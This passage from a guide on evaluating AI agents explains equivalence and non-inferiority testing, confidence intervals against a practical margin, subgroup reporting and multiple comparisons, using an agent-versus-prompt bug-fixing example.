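As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a p-value can count against the hypothesis of no difference but never in its favour. The p-value of 0.24 in the second column of the table above therefore does not show that the agent is no better than a single prompt. A large p-value may mean that the methods are equally good, or that the test was too small to detect a difference. If a large p-value were enough to show that a null matches a tool, anyone could show this by testing both on ten cases.

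An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the difference is at least as large as the margin. It then checks whether the data rule this out in both directions. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) shows that, at the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* uses a 95% interval, which is stricter.

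The table applies the 90% rule to the agent and the single prompt, with the margin of 3 points. The last two rows imagine a test with 5,000 reports:

| Reports | Only agent right / only prompt right | Agent's lead | p-value | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 / 24 | 4 points | 0.046 | 0.7 to 7.3 | Better, but perhaps not by enough to matter |
| 400 | 100 / 84 | 4 points | 0.24 | −1.6 to 9.6 | Undecided |
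| 5,000 | 450 / 350 | 2 points | 0.0004 | 1.1 to 2.9 | Better, but not by enough to matter |
| 5,000 | 405 / 395 | 0.2 points | 0.72 | −0.7 to 1.1 | Equivalent |

In the third row, the agent is almost certainly better than the prompt, but it doesn't succeed often enough to pay for itself. Only the last row shows that the methods are close to equal. The original scores of 62% and 60% on 400 reports could not have shown equivalence, however rarely the two methods disagreed. A lead of 8 reports requires at least 8 disagreements, and even with exactly 8, the interval would extend slightly above 3 points.

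Often only one direction of the difference matters. An engineer who wants to replace the agent with the cheaper prompt needs to know that the prompt isn't much worse, and it's fine if the prompt is better. A non-inferiority test fits this case because it checks only whether the agent's lead is below the margin.

### Report different kinds of case separately

An overall score can hide opposite results. Suppose that half of the original 400 bug reports include an error message that names the faulty file:

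| Reports | Agent | Single prompt | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message names the file (200) | 85% | 88% | −3 points |
| No such message (200) | 39% | 32% | 7 points |
| All (400) | 62% | 60% | 2 points |

The agent may be worth its price only on the second kind of report. The company could send each report to the method that suits its kind, which would have succeeded on 63.5% of these reports and cost less than using the agent for all of them. It would need to test this rule on new reports, because it chose the rule after seeing the scores.

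The company should also define the groups beforehand. If it tested ten groups in which the methods were equally good, it would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

To let readers check the result, the company should publish the raw scores and costs, the margin, and the number of cases that each method alone got right. McNemar's test requires these last counts, which readers can't work out from two overall percentages. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* sets a good example, with published raw scores for all 19 of its models on every test item. Many benchmark developers disclose less. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks against a checklist that includes statistical significance and comparisons with baselines, and none met all of its reporting criteria.
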